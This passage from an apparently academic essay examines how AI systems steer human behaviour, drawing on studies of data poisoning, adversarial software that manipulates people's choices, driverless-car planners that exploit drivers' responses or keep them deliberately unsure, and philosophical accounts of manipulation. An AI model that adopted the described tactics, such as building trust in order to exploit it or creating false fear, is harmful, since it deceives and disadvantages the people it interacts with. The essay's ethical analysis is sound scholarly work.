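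$$\min_{D}\; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{Cost}(D) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \text{Learn}(D)$$

The teacher picks the data D, and the learner derives a model, θ̂, from it. Risk measures how unsatisfactory the teacher finds that model. Cost measures the burden of the lesson, such as the number of examples, and η is the weight given to that burden.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data so that a system learns something that suits the attacker. For example, a spam filter might learn to let certain messages through. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) defines the attacker's objective as the distance from a target model plus the effort of changing the data, and describes "a direct mapping from teacher to attacker".

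Their simplest example uses a century of records of how many days Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, was frozen each year. The fitted trend falls by about 0.1 days a year, and an imaginary attacker wants to hide this sign of warming by changing the records so that the trend comes out flat. If the attacker minimizes the sum of the squared changes, the best attack adjusts every year's figure. If the attacker instead minimizes the sum of their absolute sizes, the best attack alters only the last year's figure, by a large amount.

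The arm's planner and the attacker are both penalized for doing too much. The planner's penalty leaves the operator largely in control, while the attacker's helps it avoid detection by keeping its changes small. Small interventions are therefore not evidence of good intentions, although asking an AI partner to keep them small is usually sensible.

Exaggeration also has a counterpart in machine teaching. Some learning programs shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid reading too much into a few examples. Suppose a teacher wants such a program to learn that y equals x. In one version of the calculation, the accurate example x = 1, y = 1 leads the program to estimate that y is only half of x. To get the right answer, the teacher has to show it x = 1, y = 2 instead. If the program shrinks its estimates twice as strongly as the teacher assumed, even that example leads it to estimate that y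 is only two thirds of x. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who is free to attach any label to an example a "lying teacher", and remark that this may raise ethical questions in education. Such a teacher can still be teaching something true, as the exaggerating arm is.

### Software trained to steer people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gives an example of the opposite combination, accurate feedback that leaves people with a misleading impression. The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people doing a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, on the imitation by trial and error, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what they had specified. They used the imitation because training the adversary on real people from the start would have taken far too many attempts. Finally, they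 tested the trained adversary on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw after each choice whether they had won. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square but could decide when. Its goal was to make people prefer one particular square, and the 157 participants chose that square 70% of the time. It did this partly by assigning wins to the other square when people were unlikely to choose it, so people never saw many of those wins. The feedback was accurate, but people were misled by which wins they saw, so checking each result for accuracy would not have exposed the manipulation.

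Another task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and to hold back when they saw a rare one. By changing only the order of the symbols, the adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials. It tended to put more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes. The adversary was steering people here too, but it exploited lapses in their performance and gave them nothing to learn.

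Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train two versions of a software player for a trust game, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the software. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the software decided how much to pay back. Both versions made generous repayments early on to encourage people to invest. The profit-seeking version then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, while the fair version went on to repay in proportion to what people invested. The fair version left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

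At least within the game, the trust people learned to place in the fair version was justified, while trust in the other version was not. The fair version still wasn't quite a teacher, because the researchers chose equality as the goal without asking the investors, and an investor who wanted to earn as much as possible might have preferred a different one. But the comparison shows that similar opening moves can build either a justified expectation or a false one, depending on how the software acts once people trust it.

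Software trained for one helpful objective can also do worse on another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes one method for training decision-support software to improve either people's immediate accuracy or their long-term learning. People made more accurate decisions with the support trained for accuracy than with the support trained only for learning. Similarly, a robot arm that corrects every command perfectly could get more cups to the table than one that teaches, but leave its user no better at operating it.

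### Beliefs that people stop testing

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to find the best way to influence choices, an aim they attribute to parents and educators as well as salesmen and politicians. The task resembled the one with the two squares. Each person made 100 choices, and each option had 25 one-cent rewards. The 3,521 participants were each paired with one competing algorithm.

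*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm that got people to choose a target option 69.8% of the time, and reports that it beat every other entry. The algorithm placed rewards on that option in a regular pattern, with gaps that slowly grew longer, and broke off the pattern whenever someone tried the alternative. People who roughly balanced their choices between the options earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for everyone else who faced this algorithm.

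Researchers disagree about which kind of method the competition's results support. Shani-Narkiss and his co-authors built their algorithm on the psychological idea that people are drawn to regularity, and they see its success as support for such qualitative approaches. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that quantitative models of choice shaped behaviour best.

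The winning pattern shows a weakness in the upkeep test. As people tried the alternative less often, the algorithm could hide more of that option's rewards, so they often found nothing when they did try it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle that produced a false estimate from incomplete evidence. Switching the algorithm off would not correct the estimate of someone who had stopped trying the alternative altogether. Similarly, a commuter who always leaves space for the driverless car never learns whether it would have waited, and a woman who thinks her robot arm is too heavy to manage may never turn the assistance off. The test is informative only if people try what they have been avoiding.

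### Steering without a model of the person

An algorithm can steer people without containing any model of how they learn. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023), people moved a mouse or finger to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a machine that had a different goal and whose actions they couldn't see. In one experiment with 20 people, the machine responded to each person's movements using a simple rule, tried a slightly different version of the rule, and shifted towards whichever version served its goal better. Over repeated rounds, people ended up close to the machine's ideal outcome and further from their own, although they were responding as well as they could to the situation it created.

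Two of those researchers later used a related technique to reach the outcome that was best for the person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) had a machine vary its rule in a similar way and track how people responded, without giving it the people's goal. It converged on the person's optimum with 80 people in the simplest version of the game, and with three further groups of 20 in more complicated versions. The experimenters set the person's goal in both studies, so neither shows how such a machine would handle goals that people bring with them.

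These machines contain no model of human learning, so an auditor could not expose the steering by removing one. The auditor would have to find out whose goal the machine's adjustments serve, and measure whether the person's bar gets shorter or taller over the rounds.

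## Whose interests the change serves, tested on driving

On a real road there is no on-screen bar to measure, and several parties have a stake in the same manoeuvre. When the driverless car edges over the line, it affects its passenger and the commuter behind, but the company also finishes the ride faster, and drivers further back may have to slow down too.

The interests criterion measures how much the change benefits the person who changes. The baseline here is a car that merges only when it finds a gap.

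### Beneficiaries and tests

Four parties can gain or lose from the manoeuvre:

- The person steered is the commuter.
- The pair is the commuter and the car taken together, with the passenger's time counted on the car's side. A pair can gain even though one of its members loses.
- The owner is the company. Its interests usually match those of the passenger, who is paying, though a nervous passenger might prefer a car that waits.
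- Third parties are everyone else on the road, such as the drivers further back and people on foot.

There are also three tests for whether the effects are acceptable. The own-lights test requires that the person being steered ends up with more of what they want, whatever the designer thinks is good for them. The no-loser test requires that nobody ends up worse off. The total test requires only that total gains exceed total losses.

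Suppose the manoeuvre saves the passenger 6 seconds and delays the commuter by 2. It fails both the own-lights test and the no-loser test, because the commuter wanted to get to work and will now get there later. But it passes the total test, because the net saving is 4 seconds. Small changes in the circumstances produce other combinations of results, as these invented figures show.

| Situation | Passenger | Person steered | Others | Own lights | No loser | Total |
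|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car merges and only the commuter brakes | +6 | −2 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The car merges and a queue behind also brakes | +6 | −2 | −5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The car merges in front of a commuter who is about to stop at a red light anyway | +6 | 0 | 0 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The car gets another driver to go first at an intersection | −3 | +2 | 0 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
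| The car ends a standoff in which both were waiting | +4 | +3 | 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Losing two seconds once is trivial, but the same commuters encounter these cars every day. Someone who loses 2 seconds to them ten times a day, 250 days a year, loses about 83 minutes a year. If he also rides in them, he gets some of that time back, and he breaks even if his own car makes one such merge for every three that other cars make in front of him. So the practice as a whole can pass the own-lights test for people who use the service but fail it for people who never do.

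Once the commuter has learned to leave space, he no longer has to brake sharply, and the merge might delay him by 1 second instead of 2. He is still a second worse off each time than he would be if the car waited for a gap, although the company could say that the lesson has saved him a second.

### Planning through the other driver's response

Software can find manoeuvres like this without anyone programming them in. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) observe that driverless cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, which made the driverless cars defensive and hard to read. Their planner instead accounts for other drivers' responses to what the car does.

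It first needs an estimate of what drivers want, which the researchers obtained by inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour. For each manoeuvre the car could make, the planner then works out the other driver's best response, and it chooses the manoeuvre that turns out best for the car once the driver has responded:

$$u_R^{*} = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\, u_R,\, u_H^{*}(x, u_R)\big)$$

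$$u_H^{*}(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x,\, u_R,\, u_H)$$

Here x is the current position and motion of both cars, u_R is what the robot car does, u_H is what the human driver does, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a planner that treats the other driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them, while one that expects them to brake merges in front.

The driver's reward, R_H, appears only in the second line. The planner uses it to predict what the driver will do, but gives no weight to whether the driver gets what they want. A designer who cared about the total could have the planner maximise R_R + λR_H, where λ is the weight given to the other driver's reward. In the example with 6 and 2 seconds, this planner would merge whenever 6 − 2λ is positive, which means whenever it values the commuter's time at less than three times the passenger's. A designer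 who preferred the no-loser test could rule out any manoeuvre that leaves other people worse off than if the car had waited for a gap.

Three behaviours emerged from the optimisation. The car merged in front of a person to slow them down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes to get them to move to a third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly to get them to go first. Anca Dragan, one of the researchers, explained the backing up in Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016). The software had learned from highway driving that people often speed up when they have more space, so it backed the car up to give them more. The researchers had not specified how the car should signal. Their user study suggested that the planner could get real people to respond as intended.

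The same planner thus delays one driver and lets another through, depending on the reward its designers choose. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), an extended version of the work, adds behaviour meant to find out what a driver is like. For example, the car inches forward at an intersection to see whether it can go through. The paper reports that such probing worked significantly better than passively watching the driver.

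Probing can also serve the person being probed. In simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a driverless car tests how fast the driver behind would like to go. If the driver wants to go fast, the car slows down to block them just as the widest gap opens in the inner lane, and they move over. Being blocked is annoying, but a driver who wanted to go faster may well be better off by their own standards. A car that never probed would assume that the driver wanted to go only as fast as the car was already going. By contrast, *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) aims to increase the total traffic a road carries, as its title indicates, and that total can rise even if some drivers arrive later.

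### Keeping influence over drivers who adapt

The 2016 planner treats people as if they always responded in the same way, which helps to explain why drivers who met such a car 36 times yielded to it less and less. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, first reported that experiment, and its rewards show how far apart the two sides' interests were. Leaving out the time steps, the rewards were:

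$$r_R = -v - 10c \qquad\qquad r_H = v - 100c - 10d$$

The person's speed is v, c is 1 if the cars collide, and d is 1 if the person leaves the road. Higher speed raised the person's reward and lowered the car's by the same amount. The two rewards therefore add up to −110c − 10d, so slowing the person down could raise the total only by preventing collisions or keeping the person on the road.

The researchers present the aim as getting people to drive at a safe speed, which would benefit third parties and perhaps the drivers too. But the reward penalised all speed, even speed well within any limit, so it fits a car designed to get other people out of its way at least as well as one designed to keep them safe.

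To restore the car's influence, Sagheb and colleagues made its behaviour harder to predict. One version added random noise to its movements, and another rewarded it for varying its path. A third rewarded it for keeping people unsure about its goals, particularly whether it was trying to avoid a collision. This version added the term λH(b) to the car's reward, where b is the person's belief about the car's goals and H measures how uncertain that belief is. The third version slowed simulated drivers more than the original planner or the noisy one did.

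They then tested it on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone kept crossing their path. The original drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The new one switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the original one spent significantly more time backing up to let people pass (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). People also seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the original drone, though that trend was not statistically significant.

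In 2025, Sagheb and colleagues tested a controller that predicts how a driver's strategy will change over many encounters. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. They made less progress with the new controller than with either the original planner or a noisy version of that planner. They found the new controller harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. At the intersection, however, it had fewer collisions than either alternative. Drivers lost points for collisions, so slower progress there need not have meant a lower score.

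According to the paper, robots should have a positive long-term influence on people, and cars that keep merging in front of drivers may make those drivers more aggressive. But the paper defines influence by the robot's own reward, so a controller could become more influential while everyone around it became worse off.

### Robotaxis that drive more assertively

Waymo's managers defend assertive driving on nearly the opposite grounds, saying it makes their cars easier to predict. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), the company's director of product management, David Margines, says an assertive driver blends in and does what other people on the road expect. He also says Waymo's data show the more human behaviours have made the cars safer. In an earlier interview with Michigan Public (2024), Waymo's head of design, Ryan Powell, says a car may edge forward at an intersection to signal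 that it is about to turn. This could help both sides, because another driver who understands the signal can avoid a standoff.

Predictability matters in judging whose interests the change serves because it lets other people plan around the car. In the experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, the car also lost its influence because it was predictable. If drivers on real roads behave similarly, a company that makes its cars erratic to maintain their influence is serving itself at the expense of other people, who could resist predictable cars.

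Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, told The Wall Street Journal that the cars had to be more assertive for the company to expand in San Francisco, because the city gets so busy. Expansion is in the owner's interest. Ludwick also said that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive, so other drivers may benefit from the change too. Neither he nor Margines described the change as a way of teaching people to yield.

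The newspaper's interviews suggest the benefits are uneven. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, used to avoid taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough, but now finds them at least as good as an Uber driver. Marc Schreiber was walking through a crosswalk when a Waymo surprised him by accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. Cossette Drossler doesn't want to be stuck behind a car that stops completely on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust Waymos to judge when it is safe to skip the full stop. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop.

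Such anecdotes show how some people reacted, but not whether drivers in general have learned to give Waymos more room. Safety figures don't show this either. In late 2025, Waymo reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That is a large benefit to third parties, but it comes from the whole driving system, so the figure doesn't show what effect assertiveness had.

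In a more recent incident, on 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a freeway so that debris could be cleared. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes how a driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated, and how the officers then closed the gap. California regulators later banned the company's robotaxis from the state's freeways, citing a string of incidents. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall, to be carried out by a software update. The recall concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, so it isn't direct evidence against assertive merging. But it does show why adding up seconds is a poor way to count the interests of people standing on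 a road, which should outweigh a few seconds of a passenger's time.

### A car that coaches its own driver

Dorsa Sadigh, who led the 2016 work, later helped to design a system in which the person who changes is meant to be the one who benefits. Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, including researchers at the Toyota Research Institute, taught novices to drive a racing circuit in a simulator. In their system, Z-COACH, the person and the software share the controls:

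$$\text{output} = \alpha \times \text{software's action} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{student's action}$$

The software first uses this arrangement to decide what to teach. The student drives two laps alone, two with the software supplying 80% of every control input (α = 0.8), and then one more alone. The software compares the assisted and unassisted laps to find the skill that improves most with help. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who called the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help the zone of proximal development. The software's choices matched those of a professional racing coach more than 90% of the time.

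For five minutes of practice, the software keeps supplying 80% of the input for two of the three controls (steering, throttle and brake) and leaves the third entirely to the student. A student practising throttle, for example, doesn't have to think much about steering. Finally, the student drives three laps with no help.

Fifty people took part, none of whom had driven on a race track. The researchers used the first 20 to choose the level of assistance, and randomly assigned the other 30 to coaching or to five minutes of practice on their own.

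| Average change from first to last laps | Practice alone | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time | −11 seconds | −29 seconds |
| Times the car crossed lane lines or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerk (lower means smoother driving) | +2.1 | −6.6 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Coached students also completed more laps within the time limit, but that difference was not significant, and their driving did not become more consistent than that of people who practised alone. The final laps were unassisted, so the students' own driving had improved, at least a few minutes later.

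Students found the coaching more challenging, but no more helpful, than the earlier laps in which the software did most of the driving. One student struggled with the steering and didn't feel any better at it during practice, but was sure afterwards that their steering had improved. As with the robot arm that Tian and colleagues tested, people may not notice a benefit at the time, so the own-lights test has to allow for benefits they recognise only after trying the skill themselves.

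The experimenters set the goal of a fast, clean lap, and the software's model of good driving was based on five laps by one experienced member of a racing club. Still, the students wanted to learn to drive the circuit, and coaching made them better at it. If Toyota sells cars with this feature, its profit will depend on helping students improve rather than on harming their interests. The institute is also behind a second system, *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which teaches advanced driving through forces the driver can feel.

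Third parties have little at stake in a simulator, but they would have more at stake on a public road. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a young woman learning to drive in her family's semi-autonomous car, which notices that she is overly cautious and teaches her to let go of the brake. She might be delighted with the result even if it puts a cyclist in front of her at risk. A lesson can pass the own-lights test and still fail the no-loser test, so a driving coach needs limits that protect people other than its pupil.

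### When everyone gains

An influence could pass all three tests and still be illegitimate. Suppose a city's driverless cars all adopted the controller that keeps people unsure whether it is trying to avoid a collision, and that, as a result, drivers stopped contesting merges, traffic flowed better and everyone got home a minute earlier. The drivers would still have a complaint, because they gave way out of a doubt that the designers created on purpose. Counting their anxiety as a harm would not answer that complaint, because drivers who calmly estimated that the car might hit them would have been misled just the same.

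Carroll and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with organ donation. Registering people as donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. Some might call this beneficial manipulation, while others might argue that it does harm by overriding people's autonomy or deliberation. Even if there is a benefit, it may not make up for the lack of agreement.

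The tests also depend on an estimate of what people want. A planner that infers this from behaviour could treat a frightened driver who always leaves a large gap as one who doesn't mind giving up space. It could then favour merging in front of timid drivers rather than pushy ones, which would raise the estimated total but leave the people least able to object worse off.

### Selfish drivers

Ordinary drivers influence one another selfishly all the time. The commuter himself probably edges into traffic when he is late, and nobody accuses him of manipulating the driver he delays. It would be odd to object to the car's behaviour when we accept the same manoeuvre from a person.

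However, human drivers may be less selfish than this suggests. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) analysed recorded traffic and found that courtesy helps to explain how people drive. The paper offers designers a way to build courtesy into a planner, and argues that driverless cars should perhaps be more courteous than today's drivers.

A fleet's choices also reach further than an impatient commuter's. One software update can make every car in a city pushier overnight, and a company can use what it learns from one driver to deal with the next. A fleet may also be harder to hold to account. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, but the law at the time did not let them cite a car without a driver. These differences are reasons to hold fleets to a higher standard, but not to forbid every manoeuvre that delays someone else.

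Much also depends on what each driver was entitled to. If the rules allowed the car to merge, the commuter had no special claim to the 2 seconds he lost. The Wall Street Journal describes a Waymo that accelerated through a four-way stop alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn. If another driver was due to go first, that driver lost a right of way the rules gave them, even if the delay was less than 2 seconds.

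So the driverless car can delay the commuter without wronging him, although it isn't teaching him for his own sake as a driving coach would. It still matters whether what he learns is true. He can plan around the car if he learns that it will move over when there is room. But if he learns to fear that it won't brake, when the software would have braked, he gives up his time because of a false belief.

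## Influence through actions and whether it bypasses reasoning

The driverless car never says anything to the commuter. It puts its nose over the line, and after enough mornings he leaves a gap. The assistive arm doesn't speak to its user either. Some people will find this suspicious in itself, because persuading someone normally means giving them reasons, and neither machine seems to give any. Their suspicion can be set out as an argument:

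1. Actions don't give people reasons.
2. Influence that gives people no reasons bypasses their reasoning.
3. Influence that bypasses people's reasoning manipulates them.
4. So an AI partner that steers people through its actions manipulates them.

The premises of this argument are true of some actions but false of many others. If they were true of all actions, the honest arm and the pushy car would both be manipulative, and their designers could fix that only by making them talk.

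### Actions as evidence

A pedestrian who sees the front of a car dip can tell that it is braking. That is a good reason to cross, even though the driver has said nothing.

Robots can move in ways that make such conclusions easier to draw. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it helps an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it. The two can conflict. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm reaching for one of two targets that are side by side. A straight reach is efficient but leaves the observer unsure which target the arm is heading for. Curving away from the other target early makes the reach longer but shows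 the goal sooner.

The paper measures legibility with this formula:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(g^{*} \mid \xi_{0 \to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}$$

Here ξ is the movement, which lasts until time T. P is the probability an observer gives to the true goal, g*, after seeing the movement up to time t, and f(t) gives more weight to the early moments. Suppose we measure this probability at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. A straight reach that produces probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores (1.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.6. A curved one that produces 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 scores about 0.87.

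Software that maximises this score steers the observer, because it chooses movements for the beliefs they will produce. But this steering depends on the observer's reasoning. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) explains that in the model Dragan and her colleagues used, the observer picks whichever goal the movement would reach most efficiently. An observer who didn't make this inference would learn nothing from the curve.

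Legible motion can also help people correct a robot's wrong guesses. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with assistive robots that have no goal of their own and have to guess what the user wants. The robot's movement reveals the guess, and the share of control it takes signals how confident the software is. A user who sees the robot arm veering towards the wrong cup can pull it back before it gets there.

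People adjust their movements for an audience too. In *Showing versus doing*, Ho and colleagues (2016) studied how people alter a demonstration when they want someone to learn from it. Learners can draw stronger conclusions if they assume that someone picked their examples to be helpful, an assumption that Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) examined.

A made-up example shows how much this assumption matters. A worker watches a robot arm touch a shelf at the 40 cm and 60 cm marks. She thinks it is equally likely that the arm can reach only from 40 to 60 cm or anywhere from 20 to 80 cm. If the arm touches points at random within its reach, she should be 90% sure that the reach is the shorter one. The longer reach is three times as wide, so two touches at these particular points are nine times as likely with the shorter reach. But if she believes the arm is showing her its limits, she can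 be practically certain that the reach is the shorter one, because an arm with the longer reach would have touched 20 and 80 cm.

Her assumption helps her learn faster, but it also makes her easier to mislead. An arm with the longer reach could touch 40 and 60, and she would be confidently wrong even though every movement she saw was genuine. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the mathematics of legibility to deception. Actions, like words, can therefore give people reasons, including misleading ones.

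### Influence that gives no reasons

Some actions give people nothing to think about. Suppose the woman's joystick buzzed unpleasantly whenever she reached across her body, until she stopped reaching that way without noticing why. This would be conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditioning and hypnosis among the clearest examples of bypassing reason, at least if they worked as well as people imagine. In the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the reordered symbols that made people press the wrong key also gave them no reason to press it.

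But the argument works only if this is true of every influence that gives no reasons, and that general claim depends on switching between the narrow and wide definitions of bypassing discussed earlier. Under the narrow definition, where the person's reasoning plays no part, the second premise is false, because a smoker can look at a graphic warning that tells them nothing new and still think about quitting.

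On the wide reading, which covers every non-rational influence, the second premise is true but the third is false, because much of this influence is innocent. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is appeals to the Golden Rule, which prompt people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they are about to do. These appeals often work through feeling more than fact, and it would be strange to call them all manipulative.

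### Carrying a table, with and without words

The argument also implies that a robot would respect people's reasoning more if it spoke. Two sets of experiments on carrying a table make this doubtful.

In the earlier set, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017, *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*) had people work online with videos of a robot called HERB. Each person clicked a button to choose which way to turn a table so that the pair could carry it out of a room. The planner ranked one direction higher because it left the robot facing the door, where its sensor could detect the exit. The researchers encouraged people to prefer the other direction by telling them the table already stood at a slight angle that way, and they excluded anyone who still chose the robot's direction. When the person and the robot chose different directions, the table didn't move.

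The 69 participants worked with one of three robots. The first never gave way, so everyone eventually had to go along with it. The second swapped roles with its partner to learn their preference. The third used the mutual adaptation described earlier, holding out at first and giving way if the person seemed unwilling to change. With the third robot, 57% of people turned the table its way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference (p = 0.036). Participants also rated the third robot as more trustworthy than the one that never gave way (p = 0.048).

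It is less clear that they saw the merits of facing the door. In another task, the person and the robot met in a corridor and had to pass on opposite sides. The researchers always set the robot's preferred side to clash with the person's, so its choice had no advantage that a person could have discovered. Still, 48% of 65 people gave way, which the researchers describe as comparable to the rate in the table task. Some of those who moved the table did look for a reason behind the robot's behaviour, and commented that it wanted to face the door. But people can also give way because they are stuck, which is a real reason to switch but isn't why the robot's plan was better. On Renzo's account, getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason is one way to manipulate them.

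*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports the second set of experiments, in which the same robot could speak. The 151 participants again did the task online.

| What the robot could do | Share of people who switched to its plan |
|---|---|
| Act only | 60% |
| Act and say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
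| Act and give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The command worked significantly better than staying silent (60%) or saying the robot knew the best way (79%), but those two didn't differ significantly from each other. People trusted the robot that gave commands about as much as the silent one, but the researchers could not establish the same for the robot that said it knew the best way. One participant complained that "he thinks that he knows better than me". In a follow-up with 52 people, the researchers dropped "I think" from the robot's statement, and 90% switched. That was not significantly more than 79%, and people remained sceptical.

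The most effective sentence was therefore a command that gave no reason, and people followed it. The other sentence sounds like an explanation, but they had no way to check it. The robot could have explained that it can't see the door when it faces into the room, and the researchers propose testing something like this. They contrast their result with research on cars, in which people drove better when told "There is an obstacle ahead," which they could check by looking.

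When people can't see why a robot is doing something, the researchers advise designers to have the robot show the reason rather than state it. If the same pair carried tables repeatedly, it might be better to let the person watch the robot fail to find the exit, which would give them a better reason to turn the table than either sentence did. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) built a planner that can make such a choice. It weighs actions that reveal what the robot can do against actions that are best given what the person knows so far. In their experiment, teams performed better with this planner than with ones that assumed people would adapt completely.

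All the table experiments used short online tasks, and people may be less accommodating when they handle a real table. But the experiments still show that speech doesn't always engage people's reasoning more than action does.

### Changing the situation or tampering with the mind

A table that won't turn is part of someone's situation, whereas a false belief is in their head. In Rudinow's story, a man uses both kinds of influence to get himself admitted to a psychiatric clinic. He deceives the police officer, but the psychiatrist sees through him and has to admit him anyway under her hospital's rules. The political scientist William Riker called influence through the situation heresthetic, or "structuring the world so you can win", and his examples include gerrymandering. Claudia Mills prefers not to call it manipulation, a word she keeps for certain wrongful attempts to change how a choice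 looks to the person making it.

Mills's distinction between changing someone's situation and tampering with their mind is hard to apply to robots and cars, which can influence people's minds only by changing something around them. It is also hard to apply to people. By Mills's wording, Iago tampers with Othello's mind when he drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious. Someone who threatens to end a friendship unless they get their way changes the victim's situation, because the threat changes the victim's options. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the threat interferes with its victim's mind at least as directly as the handkerchief does.

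Designers would do better to ask whether a person who knew everything would still have the same reason to act. The psychiatrist knows everything and still has to admit the man. A commuter who learned why the driverless car had edged over the line would still have to brake, because the car would still be there. But the police officer would have had no reason to bring in a man he knew was pretending, and a driver who gives way because he thinks the car won't stop would lose that reason if he knew it would stop.

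The silent table-carrying robot does worse on this test than it first seems to. Someone who knew that it gives way after a few refusals would have much less reason to give way first. In a further experiment, 58 people did the table task and then the corridor task. Of those who had held out in the table task until the robot gave way, 79% held out again in the corridor, and one of them explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had gone along with the robot in the table task, and so had not seen it back down, held out in the corridor. Some of this difference must come from how stubborn people already were. But participants' comments suggest that they also learned how the robot behaves and used that knowledge against it. If so, its guidance depends partly on people not knowing how it works.

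An influence that passes this test can still be wrong. The psychiatrist can complain that the man used her hospital's rules against her, and the commuter can complain that nobody asked him. Nobody interfered with their reasoning, so their complaints are about whose interests counted and who had a say.

### Good reasons that manipulate

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a partner that gives people good reasons can still be manipulating them. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. So that you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, making true claims that are easy to check and criticising people who lie. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. You had good reasons to trust him, and everything he said was true. But if you later found the plan in his journal, Gorin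 thinks you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you.

In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming, which most voters don't want her to make a priority. She finds out which policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. Gorin stipulates that these policies are the right ones, so voters chose her for good reasons, but he still thinks she manipulated them. To explain why, he builds on Mills's remark that a manipulator will use a bad reason if it works. Someone who cares only about what works will also use a good reason whenever it works better.

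One could reply that the advice was fine and that the man only prepared to manipulate you. That is plausible, but it means we can't always judge an influence by looking at one piece of it. The profit-seeking software in the trust game by Dezfouli and colleagues made generous repayments early on, and each of them was real money. Similarly, a company could have its robot arm teach a woman accurately for months so that she would believe a false warning when her subscription came up for renewal. An auditor who checked any single lesson would find it accurate.

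### Leaving out true facts

Another way to mislead people with the truth is to leave some of it out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to draw that conclusion, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

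- Anna is trying to persuade Bob of something.
- She sincerely believes that it is true and justified.
- She knows of a true fact that he might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves that fact out because it could mislead him.
- He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

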